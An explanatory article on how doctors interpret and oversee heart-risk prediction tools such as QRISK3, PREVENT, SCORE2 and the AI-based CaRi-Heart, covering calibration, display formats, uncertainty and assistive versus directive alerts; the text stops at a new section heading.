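# Clinician oversight of automated heart-risk predictions

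## What a heart-risk prediction is and how it reaches a doctor

A man of 58 who has never had a heart attack or a stroke sees his general practitioner in England. The practice's software enters his age, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking habits and medical history into the QRISK3 equation, which returns 12%. That figure is a heart-risk prediction, an estimate of how likely a person is to have a heart or blood vessel event in the future. Doctors have used such estimates for decades when deciding who should take preventive drugs. Newer software also produces them from scans and from electrocardiograms, which are recordings of the heart's electrical activity. A doctor normally decides on treatment, and clinician oversight is her job of interpreting the prediction, checking what she can and sometimes acting against it.

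The 12% is this man's estimated probability of developing cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack or a stroke, within ten years. The ten years are the time horizon, the period that the estimate covers. The estimate is based on other patients. Among those who resembled him on the items in the equation, roughly 12 in 100 developed the disease within ten years. (Strictly, a regression equation fits a curve to data from all the patients, not just those who resembled him, but the 12% can be interpreted the same way.) The result is an absolute risk, the probability that a stated event happens to a person within a stated time.

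A patient's predicted risk depends on which events the equation counts. European cardiologists previously used an equation, SCORE, that counted only deaths. Its successor, SCORE2, also counts non-fatal events, so it gives the same patient a higher figure. The European Atherosclerosis Society's *SCORE2 & SCORE2-OP* explains that the European guideline roughly doubled the boundaries between its risk categories because the risk of non-fatal disease is two to three times that of fatal disease. The time horizon matters as much. The American PREVENT equations give both a 10-year and a 30-year risk, and a woman of 40 might have 2% on the first and 12% on the second. According to Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, a summary of the 2026 American cholesterol guideline, her 10-year risk counts as low, but a statin (a cholesterol-lowering drug) is reasonable because her 30-year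 risk is above 10%.

The 12% depends on which people the equation groups the man with, so it is not a property of him in the way that his blood pressure is. *Cardiovascular disease* (2023), a guideline from England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), warns that QRISK2, an older equation still present in some practice systems, does not account for corticosteroid drugs, migraine or severe mental illness, and may underestimate risk in people with any of them. If the man takes corticosteroids, QRISK2 in effect groups him with men of his age and blood pressure in general, while QRISK3 groups him with those who also take the drugs and gives a higher figure. Both figures could be accurate for their groups, but the group QRISK3 uses is more like him.

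### Ranking people and getting the level right

Suppose a tool sorts 300 people into three groups of 100 and predicts a ten-year heart attack risk of 2% for the first group, 10% for the second and 40% for the third. Ten years later, 1 person in the first group has had a heart attack, 5 in the second and 20 in the third. The tool ranked the groups correctly, but the risk it predicted for each group was twice the rate that occurred.

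Statisticians call these two qualities discrimination and calibration. Discrimination is how well a tool ranks people who will have the event above those who will not. It is usually measured by the C-statistic, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had the event received a higher prediction than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The invented tool scores about 0.77. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the share of people who have the event, and here the tool does badly. Halving all three predictions would make its calibration exact but leave the C-statistic unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same. A doctor therefore cannot tell from a good C-statistic whether 10% of the people given a 10% risk will have the event.

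The difference affects patients because guidelines advise offering or considering treatment once a person's risk reaches a set level, called the treatment threshold. With a threshold of 10%, 200 people qualify for treatment based on the invented tool's predictions, and half of them have a true risk of 5%.

Heart surgeons met this problem with EuroSCORE, which estimates a patient's chance of dying during or soon after a heart operation. The original version ranked patients well, with a C-statistic of 0.79. In *Risk Stratification in Cardiovascular Medicine for Prognostic Assessment and Therapeutic Decision‐Making*, Saito, Tateishi and colleagues (2026) describe how the score came to overestimate mortality as surgery improved, especially in high-risk patients. Its 2012 successor was better calibrated but ranked patients about as well as the original (0.81). Several scores in daily use rank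 patients less well than either version. For CHA2DS2-VASc, which doctors use to estimate stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat, Saito and colleagues cite a pooled C-statistic of 0.675.

A larger case comes from American prevention. In Harvard Gazette's *Expanding the fight against heart disease* (2026), Romit Bhattacharya of Massachusetts General Hospital says the old pooled cohort equations overpredicted risk by roughly 40 to 50% for many patients. A guideline summary, Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), instead reports that PREVENT's estimates are about 40 to 50% lower than those from the older equations. These claims are not equivalent. If the old equation gave 10% and the new one gives 5.5%, the new figure is 45% lower, but the old one was about 80% too high, assuming the new one is correct. The summary's version is probably safer to repeat, since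 it sets out the guideline's own reasoning. However, it compares two tools, so it shows overprediction only if PREVENT's estimates are close to the true risk.

The guideline lowered the treatment threshold along with the risk estimates. Doctors used to start considering treatment at 5% on the old equations, and now do so at 3% on PREVENT. According to Guideline Central, similar numbers of American adults fall above either threshold, and trials had found that statins did more good than harm in people with a ten-year event rate of 3% or more. A treatment threshold therefore applies only to the tool it was set for. A doctor who used the old 5% threshold with PREVENT would not consider statins for some people whom the guideline includes.

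### Three families of risk tool

The oldest family consists of equations that use routine risk factors. Current guidelines mainly use three of them, all for people who do not yet have cardiovascular disease. NICE names QRISK3. The American Heart Association's *2026 Guideline on the Management of Dyslipidemia*, which replaced the 2018 version, uses PREVENT. The European Society of Cardiology's *2025 focused update dyslipidaemias* endorses SCORE2 and, for older people, SCORE2-OP.

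| | QRISK3 (UK) | PREVENT (US) | SCORE2 and SCORE2-OP (Europe) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ages | 25–84 | 30–79 for 10-year risk, 30–59 for 30-year risk | 40–69 and 70–89 |
| Event | Cardiovascular disease | Fatal or non-fatal heart attack or stroke | Fatal or non-fatal cardiovascular event |
| Time horizon | 10 years | 10 or 30 years | 10 years |
| Not for people with | Type 1 diabetes, reduced kidney function, inherited lipid disorders | Known artery disease, or LDL cholesterol outside 70–189 mg/dL | Diabetes, kidney disease, inherited lipid or blood pressure disorders |
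| Treatment threshold | 10%: offer a statin | 3%: consider a statin; 5%: start one | Varies with LDL cholesterol |

Most of the people excluded are already at plainly high risk, and a calculation might only give them false comfort. The designs differ widely in how they handle type 2 diabetes. NICE tells doctors to use QRISK3 for it, PREVENT takes diabetes as one of its inputs, and Europe has a separate equation, SCORE2-Diabetes, which adds age at diagnosis and blood sugar control. *Risk prediction models for macrovascular complications in type 2 diabetes mellitus* (An, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason for a separate tool: the Framingham score, an early American equation for the general population, leaves out such details and tends to overestimate risk in people with diabetes.

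PREVENT draws on data from more than 6 million people, according to Saito and colleagues. It uses kidney function but not race. A companion equation predicts heart failure, so a doctor needs to know which PREVENT figure she is reading. SCORE2's developers calibrated it to four levels of background risk across Europe. The same blood pressure and cholesterol therefore give different predictions in countries with different risk levels, as they should, because the share of people who go on to have cardiovascular events also differs.

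The second family, machine-learning models, uses algorithms to find patterns in large amounts of data, such as health records, scans or electrocardiograms, instead of relying on a dozen risk factors chosen in advance. An AI-ECG model takes the electrical trace and estimates either the presence of a disease, such as a weakly pumping heart, or the risk of developing one later, often from patterns that a doctor cannot see. Other models use images. CaRi-Heart, for instance, derives a ten-year risk of cardiovascular death from a CT scan of the coronary arteries, as HCPLive's *CaRi-Heart Receives FDA De Novo Authorization for Coronary Inflammation* (2026) reports. People who have had a scan or an electrocardiogram usually had one because a doctor was already worried, so a model trained on their data may misjudge the risk of people no doctor was worried about. Saito and colleagues cite meta-analyses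 in which machine-learning models are better than traditional scores at ranking people by risk (discrimination), but they list external validation and randomised trials with patient outcomes among the work still to do.

Emergency departments use a third family of scores, which predict risk over days or months. GRACE estimates the risk of death in hospital and over six months, and TIMI estimates the risk of death and coronary events. Both are for patients whose doctors have already confirmed an acute coronary syndrome, meaning a heart attack or a threatened one. HEART is for the much larger group who arrive with chest pain of unknown cause, more than 80% of whom have no such syndrome. It combines the patient's account, the electrocardiogram, age, risk factors and troponin, a blood marker of heart muscle damage. In a meta-analysis of 25 studies with 25,266 patients, which Saito and colleagues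 cite, about 99% of those with a low HEART score had no major cardiac event in the short term. Using GRACE for a patient with unexplained chest pain, or HEART for one with a confirmed heart attack, would give an estimate based on the wrong group of patients. For acute heart failure, EHMRG30-ST predicts death within 30 days.

### Prediction, diagnosis and recommendation

Two scores for a clot in the lung show the difference between a diagnosis and a prediction. The Wells score estimates the probability that a patient has a clot now, which a CT scan can confirm or rule out the same day. Once doctors have found a clot, they can use the Pulmonary Embolism Severity Index to estimate the patient's risk of dying within the next 30 days, an outcome no scan can confirm in advance.

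A ten-year forecast is even harder to check. If the man with the 12% risk has a heart attack in the fourth year, that does not show the forecast was wrong, since a 12% risk means that about 12 in every 100 such men will have one. If he reaches 68 in good health, that does not prove it right either, and if he took a statin in the meantime, nobody can tell whether the drug prevented a heart attack or he was never going to have one. An error in the number shows up only in a group of patients, and only after years. On the day of the decision, the doctor cannot compare the score with this patient's outcome, but she can ask whether the inputs are correct, whether he belongs to the population the tool is meant for, and how well it has performed in people like him.

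Research on doctors and software is limited as a guide to heart-risk predictions, because most experiments on over-reliance use diagnoses with a known right answer. Researchers can mark each of those decisions as correct or mistaken, but they can't do the same with a forecast for a single patient. If a doctor accepts a risk of 12% where a better-calibrated tool would give 6%, neither she nor an observer can see the mistake in the case itself.

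The line between diagnosis and prediction is not always sharp. Some patients with a high HEART score are already having a heart attack when the doctor calculates it, so the score is partly a diagnosis. An AI-ECG result can be either. If the result is that the heart is weak now, an ultrasound scan will confirm or refute it within days, but no test can do that for a prediction of heart failure in five years.

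Unlike a diagnosis or a prediction, a recommendation includes a judgement about how much risk justifies a treatment, given its costs and side effects. The advice for a score of 7% therefore depends on the calculator and the guideline used with it. On PREVENT, the American guideline advises starting a statin. On QRISK3, 7% is below NICE's threshold for routinely offering a statin, though NICE does not rule one out for a patient who wants it. On SCORE2, 7% is moderate risk, and doctors should consider drugs if LDL cholesterol is at least 2.6 mmol per litre. One patient would seldom get 7% from all three, since they count different events and are calibrated differently. A doctor can accept the 7% and still disagree with the advice, which comes from the people who set the thresholds.

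Emergency scores often come with a recommended action. The HEART Pathway combines the HEART score with troponin tests on arrival and three hours later, and low-risk patients then go home early. In a randomised trial with 282 patients, 39.7% left early under the Pathway, compared with 18.4% under usual care. The trial tested the score, the repeat blood tests and the discharge rule together, so the difference can't be attributed to the score alone.

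### How a score reaches the doctor

In the simplest case, the doctor asks for the prediction. *Updated Guidelines on the Management of Dyslipidemia* (White, 2026) describes PREVENT as an app that doctors use to sort patients into four risk bands. Here, the doctor is involved in every step. She decides whether the tool suits the patient, enters the values, reads the result and, in the American guideline's scheme, adjusts it for factors that the equation leaves out. She can also enter a value incorrectly, such as a blood pressure. Not every calculator is suitable, either. NICE's *Update information* (2023) records that NICE removed its reference to the online version of QRISK3 in October 2025 because healthcare professionals should not use it for direct patient care.

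The record system often calculates the score before anyone asks for it. NICE tells general practices to estimate risk from what the electronic record already contains and to invite anyone whose estimated risk is 10% or more for a full assessment, which they may decline. The full assessment is the natural point for a doctor to step in, by measuring blood pressure again and asking whether the patient still smokes. But someone whose record holds an old, favourable cholesterol result may score 8% and get no invitation, and then no doctor looks at the score. Once a practice has recorded a score of 10% or more, NICE's *Cardiovascular risk assessment and lipid modification* (2025), a quality standard, sets a three-month limit for tailored advice on diet and lifestyle, so a score based on an error in the record also starts a course of care.

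An alert goes further by interrupting the doctor's work. The software calculates the risk in the background and puts a message on the screen when the result crosses a preset level. The doctor has to decide on the spot whether to read it, dismiss it or act on it. Somebody at the hospital or the software company has already chosen the level that triggers the message, and that choice also determines which patients the doctor gets no alert about.

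The last route is a report that comes with a test. A specialist reads the heart scan, and the report, which includes the software's risk estimate, goes to the doctor who ordered the scan. Both can intervene. The specialist can see when the patient moved and the images are poor, while the ordering doctor knows the patient's history and other results but usually has to trust that the images are good. Electrocardiograms are reported in much the same way, often with a diagnosis printed by the machine for a doctor to confirm or correct. The doctor can check that diagnosis against the trace, but can't do the same for a forecast that an AI-ECG model bases on features of the trace no doctor can see.

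## How the number should be shown

A doctor who cannot check a forecast against the trace or the scan has to rely on what her screen shows. Suppose the practice software shows the 58-year-old man's result as "CVD risk: 12%" in an amber box. The figure may be sound, but she cannot tell from the box which events it counts, over how many years, how much a statin would lower it, or whether another reputable equation would have given him 7%.

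### Event, period and format

The event and the time horizon matter most, because without them the same figure can describe very different patients. A 6% risk of cardiovascular disease within ten years is below the level at which NICE tells doctors to offer a statin, but a 6% risk of cardiac death within eight years is much more serious. A general practitioner who uses QRISK3 every day is accustomed to 10% as the treatment threshold and may well apply it to a percentage that measures something else.

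Whether the screen shows "12%" or "12 in 100" probably matters less. The best-known evidence for frequencies comes from diagnosis. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors four problems, each asking how likely a patient with a positive test was to have the disease. The doctors were right 10% of the time when the problem used percentages and 46% of the time when it used whole numbers of people. Whole numbers made the calculation easier, because the doctors only had to divide the number of sick people with a positive test by the number of everyone with a positive test. A heart-risk tool has already done its calculation, so there is little reason to expect the same gain. Still, "12 in 100 men like him" reminds the doctor that the figure describes a group. The denominator should stay the same, since "1 in 8" and "1 in 25"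 are harder to compare than "12 in 100" and "4 in 100".

Labels such as "moderate" or "high", and the colours that go with them, save time but distort differences. With a cut-off at 10%, a patient on 9.9% is in amber and one on 10.1% is in red, though the difference means nothing, while a patient on 30% gets the same red as the one on 10.1%. A label also includes somebody's judgement about how much risk is too much, and a busy reader can easily take that for part of the measurement. Printing the percentage and the cut-offs beside the label solves most of this. (Colour alone would not be enough anyway, because some doctors can't tell red from green.)

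A percentile compares the patient with others of the same age and sex, but doesn't show how common events are in that group. A 40-year-old woman at the 90th percentile might have a ten-year risk of 1.5%, while a 75-year-old man at the 50th percentile might have a risk of 25%. A clinician who saw only the percentiles would think she seemed more in need of treatment than he did.

"Heart age" is the age at which someone with healthy risk factors would have the patient's risk, so a 45-year-old smoker might be told that his heart age is 60. The evidence for it comes from experiments on patients. López-González and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of the Heart Age tool for improving modifiable cardiovascular risk factors in a Southern European population* (2015), randomly assigned 3,153 people to learn their risk as a percentage, to learn it as a heart age, or to get ordinary advice. A year later,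 the heart-age group had improved the most. This suggests that heart age helps motivate patients, but doctors have to decide whether the risk is high enough to treat, and guidelines set their thresholds in percentages. Heart age is therefore better suited to the patient's copy of the results than to the doctor's.

### What treatment would change

Suppose a drug prevents a quarter of the events that would otherwise happen. If the man with a 12% risk takes it, his risk falls to 9%, a drop of 3 percentage points. If 100 men like him take it for ten years, it prevents 3 events, so doctors need to treat about 33 to prevent one. For a patient with a 4% risk, the same drug lowers the risk to 3%, a drop of 1 point, so doctors need to treat 100 such patients to prevent one event.

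| | Risk of 12% | Risk of 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Events per 100 people in ten years, untreated | 12 | 4 |
| Events per 100 people in ten years, treated | 9 | 3 |
| Relative reduction | 25% | 25% |
| Absolute reduction | 3 points | 1 point |
| People treated to prevent one event | About 33 | 100 |

A doctor could truthfully tell both patients that the drug cuts their risk by 25%, and neither would learn that one of them benefits three times as much as the other. This difference can decide whether treatment is worthwhile, because side effects are just as common in patients at lower risk. If the drug gives 2 in every 100 patients a side effect bad enough to make them stop taking it, then treating 100 patients at 12% risk prevents 3 events and causes 2 such side effects. Treating 100 patients at 4% risk causes as many side effects but prevents only 1 event. Treatment may still make sense at 4%,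 since a heart attack is usually much worse than a side effect that ends when the patient stops taking the drug, but the 25% figure alone is not enough to weigh the benefit against the harm.

Experiments show that the wording influences doctors too. In *Absolutely Relative* (1992), Forrow, Taylor and Arnold surveyed 235 doctors about trials of treatment for high blood pressure and high cholesterol, describing the same results once as a relative change and once as an absolute one. Nearly half (108) responded differently to the two versions, and 97 of them were more inclined to treat after reading the relative one.

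Akl, Oxman and colleagues found the same tendency in a Cochrane review, *Using alternative statistical formats for presenting risks and risk reductions* (2011), which pooled studies of health professionals and the public. Relative reductions were more persuasive than absolute ones by about two-thirds of a standard deviation. Participants also understood the number needed to treat less well than a plain difference in risk. The results came mostly from written answers about imagined patients, so the effect on real prescribing could be smaller. Even so, a screen that shows only the relative reduction is likely to push doctors towards treating.

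The safest display gives the patient's risk with and without treatment. For example, it might show that of 100 men like the patient, 12 will have an event within ten years if none of them takes the drug, and 9 will if all of them take it. The doctor can then see that 97 of the 100 gain nothing from the drug, because 88 would have stayed well anyway and 9 have an event despite taking it. This calculation assumes that the drug prevents the same fraction of events at every level of risk, and that the patient's untreated risk is 12%. If his true risk is 8%, the drug lowers it by 2 percentage points instead of 3.

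### How sure anyone can be of one person's risk

Even if 12% is exactly right for men like him, chance decides whether he is one of the 12 in 100. The 12% may also be wrong. A different sample of patients from the same population would have produced a slightly different equation. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval, which is narrow for ordinary patients when an equation is based on millions of people, and wider for patients with rare combinations of conditions. The man's own inputs also vary, and a blood pressure of 150 at one visit can be 138 at the next. The developers' choices, such as which risk factors to include, can make a larger difference, and the usual confidence interval does not cover those choices.

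Because of such choices, two well-calibrated equations can give the same man different risks. For example, 400 people might fall into four equal groups, according to whether they smoke and whether they have high blood pressure. The ten-year risk is 2% for people with neither risk factor, 8% for people with only one, and 14% for people with both. An equation that uses only blood pressure gives 5% to everyone whose pressure is normal and 11% to everyone whose pressure is high. An equation that uses only smoking gives 5% to non-smokers and 11% to smokers. Both equations are perfectly calibrated and have the same C-statistic. But a man who has high blood pressure and doesn't smoke gets 11% from the first and 5% from the second, so with a treatment threshold of 10%, whether he is treated depends on which equation his doctor uses.

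Pate, Emsley and colleagues found disagreements of this size in the records of about 3.9 million patients in English primary care (*The uncertainty with using risk prediction models for individual decision making*, *BMC Medicine*, 2019). They built a model using the methods of the QRISK equations, then altered it step by step by adding risk factors, allowing for regional differences and the fall in heart disease over the years, and changing how they filled in missing values. All the models had C-statistics of 0.86 to 0.87, so the usual measure gave no reason to prefer one. Yet among women with a predicted risk of 9 to 10% in the starting model, the final model's predictions ranged from 4.4% to 16.3%, leaving out the most extreme 5%. For men, the range was 4.6% to 15.8%.

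In *Consistency of variety of machine learning and statistical models in predicting clinical risks of individual patients* (*BMJ*, 2020), Li, Sperrin and colleagues applied 19 techniques, including QRISK3, standard statistical models and machine-learning methods, to the records of 3.6 million English patients. The models performed about equally well across the population, with C-statistics of about 0.87. But patients with a risk of about 10% on QRISK3 were given risks from 2.9% to 9.2% by a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees, and from 2.4% to 7.2% by a neural network. Of the 223,815 patients above 7.5% on QRISK3, 57.8% would have fallen below that level on another model.

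Some of this disagreement is avoidable. Some of the machine-learning models in Li and colleagues' comparison treated patients who had left their practice early as if they had stayed free of disease, which makes the predicted risks too low. In Pate and colleagues' study, the largest changes came from accounting for the decline in heart disease, and a model that doesn't account for it will overestimate risk in today's patients. Developers can correct both faults, but they will still face choices with no single right answer, such as which risk factors to include. The two studies therefore probably overstate how much competent models must disagree, but they show that two models with good C-statistics can give the same patient quite different risks.

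Some statisticians want doctors to see how uncertain each patient's risk estimate is. In *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* (2025), Riley, Collins and colleagues argue for calculating this uncertainty as well as the tool's average performance. One way is to draw many random samples from the original data, rebuild the model on each sample, and record the spread of predictions for the same patient. A doctor who sees "12%, range 7 to 17%" knows that the 12% is imprecise. If the range includes the treatment threshold, she has a reason to repeat the blood pressure measurement or order another test before deciding whether to treat.

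Decision theory offers an argument against showing the range. Suppose a man's true risk is equally likely to be 8% or 16%. A drug that prevents a quarter of events then lowers his risk by 2 or 4 percentage points, an average of 3, which is the same as for a man whose risk is certainly 12%. If the doctor has to decide today, the range gives her no reason to decide differently. It is useful only if she can narrow it. A wide range also lets her pick whichever end supports what she already planned to do.

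A range calculated by resampling reflects only the uncertainty about which people happened to be in the sample. For an equation built on millions of people, the range might be 11.5% to 12.5%, and a doctor would reasonably conclude that the figure was almost exact, even though a different choice of risk factors could have changed it much more. A range still seems worth showing when the score is close to a threshold and more information is available, provided the screen states what the range covers. Finding out whether it improves doctors' decisions requires trials that compare their choices with and without it, rather than surveys of whether they like ranges.

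### What the CaRi-Heart report contains

Most of these problems arise with CaRi-Heart, software that estimates a patient's risk of death from a CT scan of the coronary arteries. Doctors order the scan for people with chest pain, mainly to look for narrowed arteries. NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in adults with suspected coronary artery disease* (2026), the scope for its latest assessment, cites a large British cohort in which about 81% of patients had no obstructive narrowing. Hospitals usually reassure such patients and send them back to their general practitioner, but some later have heart attacks. CaRi-Heart measures inflammation, which a standard scan report leaves out. An inflamed artery changes the fat around it, making the fat look slightly different on the scan. The software expresses this difference as a fat attenuation index, or FAI.

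The hospital sends the scan and some clinical details to the manufacturer, Caristo Diagnostics, whose operators run the analysis and return a report within 48 hours. The report gives the index for each of the three main coronary arteries and an FAI-Score, which converts each index into a percentile for the patient's age and sex, with charts showing where the patient stands. It also gives the CaRi-Heart Risk, a percentage that combines the inflammation with plaque, narrowing and risk factors such as smoking and diabetes. A hurried reader could confuse the percentile with the absolute risk because both appear in the same report.

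The overall FAI-Score is the highest of the patient's three artery percentiles, which makes high scores more common than they sound. Only 10% of the reference population is above the 90th percentile for any one artery, but if the arteries varied independently, 27% would have at least one of the three above it. Inflammation in one artery probably occurs with inflammation in the others, so the true share should be between 10% and 27%.

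CaRi-Heart Risk estimates the chance of a fatal cardiac event within eight years. NICE's *Review decision* (2025) lists its categories as low or medium below 5%, high from 5% to just under 10%, and very high from 10%. A patient with a score of 6% is therefore "high" on CaRi-Heart, though 6% on QRISK3 would be below NICE's threshold for offering a statin.

### From research tool to NHS use

NICE's *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in suspected coronary artery disease* (2023) restricted the software to research. Based on a study of 3,912 people, the committee agreed that it probably improved the prediction of cardiac death, but the study compared CaRi-Heart with a risk model that British doctors did not use. The external assessors also suspected that the German data used to test the software might have contributed to its development, which the company denied. A more accurate prediction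 has little value to a patient unless it changes what the doctor does, and the committee's more basic objection was that nobody had defined which treatments should follow from a result and there was no evidence on whether patients did better.

By November 2025, NICE had enough new evidence to plan an update. In a British cohort of 3,393 people, the software predicted cardiac deaths and other major events, including in people without obstructive disease (badly narrowed arteries). It appeared to overestimate risk in people with obstructive disease, so clinicians may need to interpret its percentages more cautiously for those patients.

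The review also describes a study from 2021 and 2022 in which clinical teams at four NHS trusts recorded how they would manage 744 patients, using the normal information and QRISK3. The same professionals then saw the CaRi-Heart reports and recorded what they would change. They changed the plan for 45% of patients, starting a statin for 24%, raising the dose for 13%, and adding other treatments for 8%. The other treatments were mostly colchicine, an anti-inflammatory drug that NICE did not recommend for this purpose.

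The report clearly had a strong influence, but the study could not show that the new plans were better, because nobody knew the patients' true risks. The study also had no group of doctors who reconsidered their plans without a report, some of whom might also have changed their minds. And because it did not compare different versions of the report, it does not show whether the percentage, the percentile or the label caused the changes.

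On 29 July 2026, Caristo Diagnostics (2026) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised CaRi-Heart through its De Novo route, which is for new kinds of device. NICE published a recommendation for NHS use on 2 December 2026, and the company announced it the same day in *Caristo Wins NICE Backing to Uncover Hidden Heart Risk Across the UK* (2026).

Press accounts differ on whom the recommendation covers. According to LBC's *NHS approves AI tool that predicts heart attacks a decade in advance*, doctors can now use the software for everyone in England who has a cardiac CT scan after chest pain. According to the manufacturer, cited in the Greek report *Εγκρίθηκε στην Αγγλία σύστημα ΑΙ που προβλέπει ένα έμφραγμα 10 χρόνια πριν* (Newsbomb), it covers only adults whose scan shows no significant narrowing. The narrower account fits the evidence better because the score appears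 to overestimate risk in people with obstructive disease. A doctor should check NICE's wording before relying on the score for a patient with a significant narrowing.

The decision followed an NHS pilot of more than 1,600 people. LBC reports that about half of them started a statin or took a higher dose after a CaRi-Heart analysis. The 744-patient study had a similar result and the same limitation. Both measured changes in prescribing, which may or may not lead to fewer heart attacks.

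The estimates of lives saved come from modelling. University of Oxford researchers calculated that there could be 129 fewer cardiac deaths for every 5,000 people whose scans go through the software, which is about 2.6 for every 100 people, or one for every 39. For England's 300,000 scans a year, that would be 7,740 fewer deaths. Adevărul's *Riscul de infarct poate fi estimat cu până la 10 ani înainte* (2026) explains that the model counts deaths avoided over the patients' lifetimes, though a reader of the LBC article could easily take the figure for a yearly saving. An earlier cost-effectiveness model, which NICE reviewed in 2025, put the lifetime reduction in cardiac deaths at 12% and assumed that every patient took the treatment prescribed. NICE was unsure whether statins would work as well in CaRi-Heart's risk groups as in the groups studied in trials.

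### Eight years or ten

NICE's scope of March 2026 describes CaRi-Heart Risk as the risk of cardiac death within eight years, and the external assessors, Hafermann, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), describe it the same way in *CaRi-Heart for predicting cardiac risk in adults with suspected coronary artery disease*. Caristo Diagnostics and the trade publication MedTech Dive describe the American version as giving the risk of cardiovascular death within ten years. Cardiovascular death is broader because it normally includes fatal strokes. Each description is right for its own version, and neither version gives the risk of having a heart attack.

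| Account | Event | Period |
|---|---|---|
| NICE's scope, March 2026 | Cardiac death | 8 years |
| Caristo Diagnostics on the US version, July 2026 | Cardiovascular death | 10 years |
| LBC on a patient in Oxford | Fatal cardiovascular event | 10 years |
| LBC's headline | Heart attack | 10 years |

The claim about predicting heart attacks a decade ahead probably comes from research on the inflammation score. In an earlier announcement, Venturi Cardiology and Caristo Diagnostics said that the FAI-Score predicted fatal and non-fatal cardiac events at least ten years in advance. People with more inflammation went on to have more events, so the score ranks patients by risk. The percentage in the report is still the risk of death, not the risk of having a heart attack.

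The patient in Oxford, a 75-year-old rower, learned that he had a 13.4% risk of a fatal cardiovascular event within ten years, which counts as very high. His report may have used a ten-year version of the score, or somebody may have changed eight years to ten in retelling it. His category is the same either way. If the risk is equal in every year, 13.4% over ten years is about 10.9% over eight, still above the 10% cut-off. For another patient, the period could change the category. A ten-year risk of 11% is about 8.9% over eight years, so a doctor who applied the eight-year cut-offs to the ten-year figure would call the patient "very high" risk when "high" was correct. The report and every letter that repeats the percentage therefore need to state "risk of cardiac death within 8 years", or whatever is true of the version in use, beside it.

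A doctor can't tell from a relative risk alone whether a patient needs treatment. Caristo Diagnostics' *Caristo's CaRi-Heart FAI-Score Demonstrates Superior Prognostic Capability in Landmark Study* (2026) links very high inflammation to a 14.1 times higher risk of cardiovascular death in people with no calcium in their coronary arteries. These people usually have a low risk to begin with. Multiplied by 14.1, a starting risk of 0.2% would become 2.8%, and a starting risk of 1% would become 14%.

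Shares of events can also mislead when groups differ in size. Venturi Cardiology and Caristo Diagnostics pointed out that people without obstructive disease had twice as many cardiac events as people with it, but there were also far more people without it. In the figures Newsbomb reports from the same research, people without obstructive disease made up 81% of patients and had 66% of the events. The other 19% had 34% of the events, so a person with obstructive disease was about 2.2 times as likely to have an event.

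### Telling the patient, and knowing what to do

The clinical experts who advised NICE in 2026 warned that doctors need to communicate CaRi-Heart results carefully, because people interpret risk very differently depending on their circumstances. A high score could make a patient anxious about a heart attack that may never happen, and some patients may worry that a recorded risk will affect their job or insurance. In the 2023 assessment, a patient expert told NICE that a high-risk result could still help people if they had clear information about treatments and how to lower their risk.

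In March 2026 there were no established guidelines on how CaRi-Heart results should affect treatment, although the company supplied advice on interpreting its report and the pilot used a treatment algorithm. A doctor could therefore tell a patient that his risk was "very high" without having an agreed standard for what to do about it beyond the usual preventive care.

Two American studies are examining what doctors do with the report. In SMART-CCTA-1, which is planned to include about 300 patients, doctors record a recommendation before and after they see the CaRi-Heart analysis, as in the British study. CARE-CCTA, which is planned to include about 15,000 participants and is expected to finish in January 2028, examines whether the analysis changes decisions about treatment and referral. As NICE describes them, both studies measure changes in doctors' decisions, so neither is designed to show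 whether the analysis helps patients live longer.

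## Alerts and recommended actions

A display that gives a doctor only the patient's risk, such as "12% risk of cardiovascular disease within 10 years", is what specialists in prediction models call assistive. If it also recommends an action, such as "offer a statin", they call it directive. *Evaluating the impact of prediction models* (Kappen, van Klei and colleagues, 2018) sets out this distinction, and its definition of directive includes displays that give only the advice, without the number.

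An assistive display shows only a risk percentage, so the doctor can weigh it against factors the tool doesn't include, such as the patient's frailty. But she must then decide what to do about it, and on a busy day she may carry on with what she had planned. A directive display recommends an action, which saves her that step and makes her more likely to act, even when the recommendation is wrong. For example, if a patient's record contains someone else's cholesterol result, a doctor shown only the percentage might notice that it seems too high, but if the display tells her to prescribe, she can do so without thinking about the percentage.

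### The same model with and without advice

Kappen and colleagues tested both kinds of display with one model in one hospital, which they believed nobody had done before. The model predicts nausea and vomiting after an operation. These outcomes are very different from heart disease, but they appear within a day, so the researchers could count them quickly.

*Impact of risk assessments on prophylactic antiemetic prescription* (Kappen and colleagues, 2014) reports a trial that randomised 79 anaesthetists, who treated about 12,000 patients. One group saw each patient's predicted risk of nausea and vomiting on screen during the operation, with no advice about drugs. They gave twice as many preventive anti-sickness drugs as the other group, and gave more to patients at higher risk. Yet 41% of their patients had nausea or vomiting, compared with 43% in the other group, a difference that chance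 could easily explain.

The researchers then added a treatment recommendation to the percentage. *Impact of adding therapeutic recommendations to risk assessments from a prediction model* (2015) compared patients treated before the change with those treated after it, 1,483 in all. Anaesthetists gave higher-risk patients 0.5 more drugs on average than before, and the odds of sickness fell by 40%. If 43% of patients would otherwise have been sick, that reduction would lower the figure to about 31%.

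The comparison favours the directive display, though not conclusively. The second study was not randomised. Of its 42 anaesthetists, 34 had taken part in the earlier trial and received its results, which may have made them more willing to prescribe. Kappen and colleagues also could not determine why showing the number alone had not helped patients. The model ranked patients only moderately well (C-statistic 0.68), the anaesthetists may still have given too few drugs, and the drugs may have worked less well than expected.

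The anaesthetists' accounts help explain the appeal of advice. They usually chose anti-sickness drugs by intuition, and using a probability took effort. In *Clinician perspectives and recommendations regarding design of clinical prediction models*, clinicians who care for deteriorating hospital patients were warier of being told what to do, and did not want software to replace their judgement. This may be because an anaesthetist deciding how many preventive drugs to give has one narrow choice to make, whereas a doctor whose patient is getting worse first has to find out why.

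Kappen and colleagues add that a number alone can be enough where doctors already think in probabilities. Preventing heart disease is one such field. An English general practitioner who sees 12% on QRISK3 knows that it is above NICE's threshold, so the number alone is close to a recommendation for her. Few doctors have a comparable threshold in mind for a patient's risk of dying within a year.

### A risk of death with no plan attached

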